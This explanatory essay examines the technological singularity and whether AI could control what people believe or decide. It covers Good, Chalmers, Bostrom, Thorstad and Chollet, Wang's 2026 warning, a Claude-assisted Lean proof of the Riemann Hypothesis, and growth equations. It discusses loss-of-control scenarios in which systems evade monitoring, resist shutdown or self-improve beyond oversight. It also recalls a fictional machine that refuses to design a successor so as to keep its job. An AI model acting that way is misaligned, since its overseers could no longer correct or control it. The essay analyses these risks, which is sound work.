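# The technological singularity and the risk of AI taking control of human reality

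## What do "the singularity" and "AI controlling human reality" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to predict or control. Most versions of the idea start from AI that can do AI research. If such systems help to build better systems, which then help to build even better ones (recursive self-improvement), years of advances might come within months or less. This acceleration is called an intelligence explosion. It is expected to produce superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

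People often add that such AI could decide what human beings perceive, believe and choose. This is a separate claim, about power over minds rather than the speed of technology, so evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. A chatbot of ordinary ability could mislead millions of people even if technological progress had stalled, and machines could transform physics and medicine within a year without changing anyone's politics.

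### Where the word came from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing to infinity.

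Ulam's sentence was not about thinking machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, later applied the word "singularity" to such machines. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni* he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" spread the idea widely online. Vinge expected the transition to end the human era, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He drew part of his case from writing fiction, arguing that a novelist cannot write a convincing character who is much cleverer than any human, because humans cannot express such a mind's thoughts.

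In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Such consistency is unusual. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, predicted in 1988 that the computing capacity for human-level AI would exist before 2010, but ten years later he expected human-level AI by 2040.

In 2026 several leaders of the AI industry began to speak of the singularity in the present tense, though they probably did not all mean the same thing by it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", but he also called the transition part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of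 Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its foothills. Elon Musk wrote "Welcome to the Singularity" on 22 November, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Kurzweil describes the singularity as steadily accelerating change, and he extends existing trends up to and beyond the arrival of superhuman machines. The simplest such trend is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Something that doubles every year doubles in the year before 2045 and again in the year after, so the curve has no special point, and any date singled out on it depends on a threshold that somebody picks.

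Vinge uses "the singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. People cannot foresee what minds far better than theirs will do, so they cannot foresee a world in which such minds make the important decisions. This limit does not depend on how soon superhuman machines arrive. If they took two centuries, the world after their arrival would be just as hard to predict.

Good's idea is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each gain in machine ability brings the next gain sooner. The growth rate itself changes, so the old trend no longer predicts future progress.

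Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that these ideas compete with each other. He reasoned that anyone who extrapolates a smooth curve to 2045 and then describes life there is claiming to see past Vinge's limit, and that a smooth curve leaves no room for Good's sudden upswing. This seems right about Kurzweil, but it does not show that all three ideas exclude each other. An intelligence explosion would be one way to reach Vinge's limit, and a person can extrapolate the price of computing without claiming to know what the computers will do.

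This distinction affects how to interpret evidence of AI progress. Steady acceleration predicts a constant doubling time in some measure of AI ability, so a constant doubling time is not by itself a sign of an explosion, which would make the doubling time shrink. None of the three senses requires a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a finite time. Altman's "one crazy exponential" fits Kurzweil's sense. Musk was instead announcing the arrival of superintelligence, which is also hard to define. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is stricter than the usual definition about breadth but looser about how far AI must surpass humans. As Outlook India noted, there is no agreed technical threshold, so people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

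### What "control of reality" could mean

"Reality" is at least as hard to define. Sometimes people use it to mean the physical world, which an AI could control directly. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent whose task is to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts how the agent converts the solar system into "computronium", matter that does nothing but compute, to get more computing power for the problem. The agent doesn't need to deceive or persuade anybody to do this.

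Control of the information people receive is quite different. Whoever decides what a search engine, news feed or chatbot shows someone decides much of what that person can know, without having to move any physical object. Another kind is control of decisions. If software approves loans, allocates hospital beds and drafts laws that legislators pass unread, it determines what happens even if every citizen has accurate beliefs and dislikes the result. One kind of control can lead to another, since voters with false information elect governments, and governments control land and armies. But a system might have any one kind without the others.

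A workable definition has to cover the last two without also covering every advertisement and schoolteacher. Control of human reality therefore means shaping what people believe, what they want or what is decided, to the point where they can no longer notice and correct it. Control of the physical world counts only if someone uses it for one of those ends. By this definition, Bostrom's agent doesn't control anyone's reality, though what it does is worse.

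Influence becomes control when people can no longer correct it, however strong or weak it is. A surgeon might change a patient's mind completely in ten minutes, but the patient can still ask a second surgeon, read the research, or complain afterwards. A slight slant in every answer from a town's only source of news may move each reader very little on any given day, yet it may go on for decades because nobody has anything to compare it with. Correction limits how long a bad influence lasts. Without it, the duration depends on whatever is doing the influencing. To correct an influence, someone must notice that something is off, have an independent standard to check it against, and have the means to act on what they find. An influence that takes away any one of these conditions has become control.

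The definition concerns people's loss of the ability to correct what they believe, both individually and collectively. Parents shape their children's language and moral outlook, but they don't generally meet the definition, because children grow up, meet people with different upbringings, and revise a good deal of what they were taught. The definition is harder to apply when the ability is only weakened. People may be able to check a claim in principle but never do so because it takes an afternoon, and no sharp boundary separates that case from real inability. The definition also doesn't require a motive. A system could meet it without any plan, and so could a company or a government that uses AI as a tool.

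### The combined argument

When people join the two claims, the reasoning usually has four steps, though they seldom write all of them down.

1. AI progress explodes: AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances arrive within months or less.
2. The resulting systems far exceed people at influencing people.
3. The systems, or those who run them, use that ability against people's interests.
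4. People cannot correct the influence, because they do not notice it or no longer have the means to undo it.

The probability of the chain is the probability that all four steps hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the first step a probability of 70 per cent, and each later step 70 per cent if the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The conclusion could be more probable than the chain, since people could lose the power to correct AI in a way that skips some of the steps.

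AI systems could become very persuasive without an intelligence explosion, through ordinary, steady progress or through training specifically for persuasion. A government whose citizens can't easily get information elsewhere could use even a mediocre system against them. People could also lose the means to correct errors without any persuasion, by handing over one job after another to AI until nobody remains who can do the work or check it. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

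An earlier step could also happen without leading to the next, which would be reassuring. An intelligence explosion might produce machines that are superb at mathematics and code but poor at handling people. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Very persuasive machines might use that skill to help people, as a good doctor does. If they abused it, people who kept other sources of information might notice.

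In the oddest combination, people can no longer correct the AI but are not mistreated, and some people in the industry apparently expect this. In *Handing over humanity*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and who thought humanity would inevitably end up permanently ruled by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. People who agree on every technical forecast can still disagree about whether such rule is against people's interests. Anyone who counts self-government among those interests will say it is, however kind the ruler, while someone who counts only health, comfort and pleasure may well say it isn't.

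### Wang's warning of November 2026

Both ideas appear in a long post that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published on X on 22 November 2026. Wang wrote that in December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began to ace the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose hardest problems take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business. He argued that models then lacked specialist knowledge and the ability to act on their own, and that developers closed much of that gap in two years. Now, he wrote, AI had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. He called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and the work of "an alien mind that we don't understand", according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*.

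Wang then turns to the singularity. He argues that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis did, so models will automate it and improve themselves, and that nearly every field may then advance faster than people can understand or monitor. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

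In terms of the four steps, Wang argues for the explosion and concludes that people could not correct what follows. The passages quoted in the press do not discuss persuasion. He is concerned with who commands decisions and, before that, with whether people control AI, which differs from whether AI controls people. A driver whose brakes fail loses control of the lorry without being controlled by it. According to Outlook India's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 ties loss of control to systems that evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. A system could do all of this without changing anyone's beliefs.

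The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Wang relies on is recent but already well checked. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis properly, that the code compiles, that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems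 depend on only three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof. It also reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation for human readers but does not derive one of the necessary arithmetic bounds.

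In this case, AI went beyond human understanding, but people could still catch its errors because the checking did not depend on trusting Claude. Sutherland did run his checks with the help of Anthropic's coding tool, but the programs that check the proof are an older kind of software that rigidly follows rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these programs exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. It appears that people can correct an AI they don't understand if they have an independent check, but very few claims about politics, medicine or a person's own life come with one.

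Wang's inference from the proof to self-improving AI is weaker than the proof itself. Claude did not work alone, since Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of the mathematics. Software can also mark a proof right or wrong at once, whereas much of AI research consists of experiments that take time and computing power, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. However, Understanding AI points out that such mathematics resembles the optimisation work that makes models more capable, and Yudkowsky regards this theorem as the warning sign that people had named in advance. The proof is fair evidence that AI can do the parts of AI research that software can score, but it is hardly any evidence about AI's skill in influencing people.

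According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang wrote in a second post that "this path is not inevitable" and recalled that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's, to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people and customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. Wang wants the whole industry to leave what he calls its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observed that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

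## Why would machine intelligence explode, and do the arguments hold?

Wang's inference from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to self-improving AI is a recent version of an argument more than sixty years old. The people who first made it had no capable AI to observe, so they reasoned from what intelligence is and what it lets its owner do. Nobody has yet observed a full intelligence explosion, so the case for one still rests partly on that reasoning.

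### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a couple of sentences for it. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
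4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition and his remark about design imply that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but they don't yet imply an explosion. Since people built the machine, a better designer than people could presumably build something better than the machine, but Good did not say how much better. If each machine surpassed its maker by only half as much as its maker had surpassed its own, the machines would keep improving forever but would never be twice as far ahead of people as the first one was.

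Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with the intelligence of a man, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building such a machine because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good gave no evidence for his ratio. If the step beyond human intelligence cost a million times as much as the step up to it, the first human-level machine would not lead to an intelligence explosion for a long time.

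He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to be good with language, which fits today's AI fairly well. The missed date doesn't refute his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

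The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply what Good had left out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

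1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

In Chalmers's conclusion, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the claim is more cautious than it looks. It would still hold if superintelligence arrived thirty years after AI+, which few people would call an explosion. Chalmers does think it reasonable to expect the later steps within years.

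For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and intelligent observers would find themselves only on planets where it had succeeded.

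The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. People can already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to refine that method until it yields geniuses. By contrast, programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers assumes, in what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI+ that is more intelligent than its maker by a certain proportion can then make a successor that surpasses it by at least the same proportion. The successor can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence.

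How far intelligence rises depends on whether the gains from one generation to the next hold steady or shrink. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the systems are more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers the possibility that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case, no generation exceeds the starting point by more than about 21 per cent.

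A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or a motive to prevent the explosion. It would be a defeater if AI companies kept most of their computing power for customers, as Wang and Zuckerberg ask. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not impose one because it would only make a foreign power more likely to reach advanced AI first. The machines might also refuse to build better ones. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answered that it could gradually improve itself instead.

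If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, the systems lack an ability that the argument assumes they have. Diminishing returns therefore don't count as a defeater, and the condition "absent defeaters" doesn't rule them out.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires some ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link is a further assumption, since programming ability might explode without much gain in skill at waging war or making peace.

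### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a way to think about speed:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence rises quickly if optimisation power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both.

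Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 on some scale, and effort and recalcitrance also start at 1. The system then gains 1 unit in the first year. Later gains depend on how effort and recalcitrance change. The table recalculates both once a year.

| Source of effort | Recalcitrance | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant rate | Constant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
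| The system, in proportion to its intelligence | Constant | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| The system, in proportion to its intelligence | Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 |
| The system, in proportion to its intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The system, in proportion to its intelligence | Rises with the square of intelligence | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

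The system improves itself in every row but the top one. In one case its intelligence passes 1,800 within four years, and in another it barely triples. Recursive self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom expects something like explosive growth. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his book, lists his three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He considers a slow takeoff unlikely, and supports this with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months while human effort stays constant. The same effort would then produce ever larger gains, so recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, must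 be falling as the systems improve.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a system in Bostrom's model takes seven and a half months to double its intelligence. It is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start just before the end of month 18, and its modelled intelligence becomes infinite at the end of that month. These figures assume that people keep their effort constant and that the system, which starts level with them, adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence.

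Thorstad rejects both of the model's assumptions. Chips did improve at roughly that pace, but computers did not become more intelligent at the same rate as chips gained transistors. The research effort was not constant either, since doubling the capacity of chips took about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. This history suggests that recalcitrance rises, in which case Bostrom's own formula would not produce even exponential growth.

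Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems would be easy to improve. The first simulated brain might be easy to streamline, an AI might read a whole library, and its owners might buy it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all this could happen but sees no reason to think such gains would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

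A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* also found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. The reader noted that extra hardware and reading material bring one-off gains, and concluded that the case has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. This seems right, and it is a better argument than the one from Moore's law. Even if improvement gets harder, AI might add so much effort that progress speeds up anyway.

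### How much evidence does the claim need?

Thorstad criticizes more than Bostrom's model. He is willing to assume that machines can approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" has a definite meaning. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

He begins by arguing that the burden of proof is on those who predict such growth. It has a low prior probability, so they need strong evidence, and showing that it's possible isn't enough. Even a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is instead a little over eight billion, and demographers expect it to level off.

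A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, replied that the world economy's long-run growth has accelerated in roughly this way, so it isn't extraordinary to assume that an old pattern will continue. This lowers the burden of proof somewhat, but population growth also accelerated for a long time before it slowed. The commenter also accepts that accelerating economic growth wouldn't directly establish accelerating growth in intelligence.

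The amount of evidence needed also depends on the size of the claim. Other readers in the same discussion asked why the growth has to last so long, since people might lose control of their future soon after machines overtook them. They were told that a short burst of growth would be impressive but would hardly amount to a break in history. However, an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense only requires years of progress to happen within months, which takes much less evidence to support than a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

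### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet the growth in crop yields slowed. Better researchers might not escape this, because the remaining problems are harder. Even a small decline in returns would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

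Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He answers briefly that a 10 per cent gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of much more than 10 per cent. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design abilities was relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

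Thorstad makes two objections to this example. First, it comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would continue through a long series of improvements. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If Chalmers spoke only of design ability, he would have to show that Turing's machines were themselves good designers, and it isn't clear that they could design anything.

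These objections defeat the example, but they don't show that returns would fall too fast for an explosion. The commenter on *Summary* points out that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research AI systems can do. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes nine and the one after that less than seven. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the intervals lengthen to eighteen months and then twenty-seven.

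Thorstad is right that proponents cannot ignore how hard it is to find new ideas. But his examples come from fields such as wheat breeding, where discoveries did not produce more researchers. A better AI system might carry out the next round of AI research itself, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow part can hold up a whole process. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He adds that hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and that nobody should expect all of them to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

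He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his own example shows only that a bottleneck limits how much research can speed up. If AI can't speed up one-tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times faster. That rules out a thousandfold speed-up, but a tenfold one would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which many people would already call an intelligence explosion. If AI can't speed up half of the work, research can at most double in speed, however clever the AI is.

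Chalmers's fallback argument runs into the same difficulty. He argues that even if intelligence stopped rising, faster computers could produce some of the effects of an explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his original article, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Such a being would think much faster than the project's scientists, but it would still need time to obtain the uranium.

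Hardware progress also faces physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense chips are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad takes the slowdown of Moore's law as a warning that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits.

Chalmers accepts that intelligence has physical limits, but argues that humans are unlikely to be close to them, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of the highest possible intelligence. He also grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. We can therefore infer from physical limits that an explosion must end, but not whether it would end just above human intelligence or far beyond it. These limits are a stronger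 objection to claims about speed. A chip factory takes years to build, so an explosion within days would have to come almost entirely from better software on existing chips.

### Does intelligence keep pace with its inputs?

Computers have become much faster and gained far more memory. If intelligence rose in proportion, it would grow exponentially for as long as that trend continued. Thorstad denies that intelligence rises in proportion. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Gains under scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its size, data and computing power, are also less than proportional. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion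 in 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The evidence from games is less clear than it looks, because the result depends on how skill is measured. Researchers rate chess and Go players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers had warned about this problem in general, writing that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one.

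This answer also weakens the case for an explosion, because if a change of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, a steeply rising curve on a chart of intelligence proves little. Thorstad asks for a measure that grows exponentially and would also explain why the systems become better at designing AI. A natural candidate is the amount of useful AI research a system can do, since that research contributes to the next system.

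His objection succeeds against anyone who infers an explosion from better hardware alone. It is weaker against the claim that AI systems that do research might multiply, because a thousand copies of a system can do more research than one, even if none of them is smarter.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed the idea of intelligence behind Good's argument. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argued that a mind solves particular problems, with a particular body, in a particular environment, so an engineer can't increase intelligence by improving the brain alone. Chollet asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, tools, books and institutions. No individual person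 has built an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet expected that no individual AI would either, though civilisation as a whole might do so gradually.

Science was Chollet's main example of a system that already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. Yet he judged that scientific progress had been roughly steady while the number of scientists and their spending had grown exponentially. Each field becomes harder as it advances, researchers must study longer and specialise more, and larger communities find it harder to coordinate.

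Yudkowsky published a reply within weeks. He argued that general intelligence only needs to solve the kinds of problems that occur in an orderly universe, not every conceivable one. To show how far this can go, he pointed out that humans designed spacecraft using brains that had evolved for life on the savannah, with no further changes to their basic structure. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed the role of the body and culture in intelligence. He wrote that if intelligence needs them, engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, although this would take more resources.

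Science also differs from self-improving AI in that it has given scientists better tools but not better brains, and it has not allowed a laboratory to copy its best researcher overnight. So the steady progress of science doesn't show that AI research would advance as steadily once AI did the work. Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss. The environment hardly slows an AI that works on proofs in Lean, because the computer itself can check them, but an AI that studies how people live has to wait for their lives to unfold.

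### The assumption that carries the most weight

The argument depends most heavily on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad can grant human-level AI and still reject an explosion, because he expects successive gains to shrink. Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

Chalmers notes that the thesis needs to hold for only one kind of system, as long as the gains last for enough generations to reach superintelligence. This makes the thesis more plausible. It also makes it a factual claim about particular machines over a particular range, which no definition of intelligence can establish.

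A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley parodied Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The steps are the same, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain can only learn so much.

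People know these facts about teaching from experience. AI design may well be different, but no one can show that by argument alone. Someone has to measure how much research each new system adds and how much harder the next improvement becomes.

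## What kind of growth would count as a singularity?

An intelligence explosion depends on whether the research that AI systems add grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Researchers usually study this question with a growth equation. The equation shows which assumptions lead to acceleration, and which of those would make a quantity reach infinity on a particular date, but it can't predict what AI will do.

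### The growth equation

The simplest version is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A stands for AI capability or efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much the current level of A affects the speed of improvement. Doubling A makes improvement twice as fast if p is 1, about 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

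Suppose that k is 1 and that A also starts at 1.

| Time | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

At time 1 the highest curve is less than twice as high as the lowest, so an observer with rough measurements might not be able to tell them apart. The curves differ in their doubling times. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. When p is 1.5, each takes only 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

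That endpoint is a mathematical singularity, and this equation has one whenever p is above 1. It may still be a long way off. With p at 1.1, for example, A does not reach infinity until time 10.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. For example, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that corresponds to p = 2. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the curve covered two thousand years of data and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the curve was rising almost vertically, but the real population was not.

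### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the way research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is each one's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some researchers will try the same idea or wait for each other's results, so economists normally assume that λ is no higher than 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

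The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI: developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes brought easy gains that can't be repeated. If β is 1, a research team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

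With any β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population, which grew as technology improved and supplied more researchers. Thorstad's historical figures for chips, crops and drugs fit this explanation, since they all show more research going into each advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a stable rate.

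*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold, allowing for duplicated work and for new ideas becoming harder to find. The number of human researchers couldn't grow that fast. In a scenario the paper describes as conservative, AI raises total research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers.

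Jones's equation changes once AI does the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, A, because a system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant and can take the place of k. What remains is the simple growth equation, with

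p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the benefit of extra AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of the work. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, p is 1.3 and the model goes to infinity. If β is 0.9, p is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate gradually falls.

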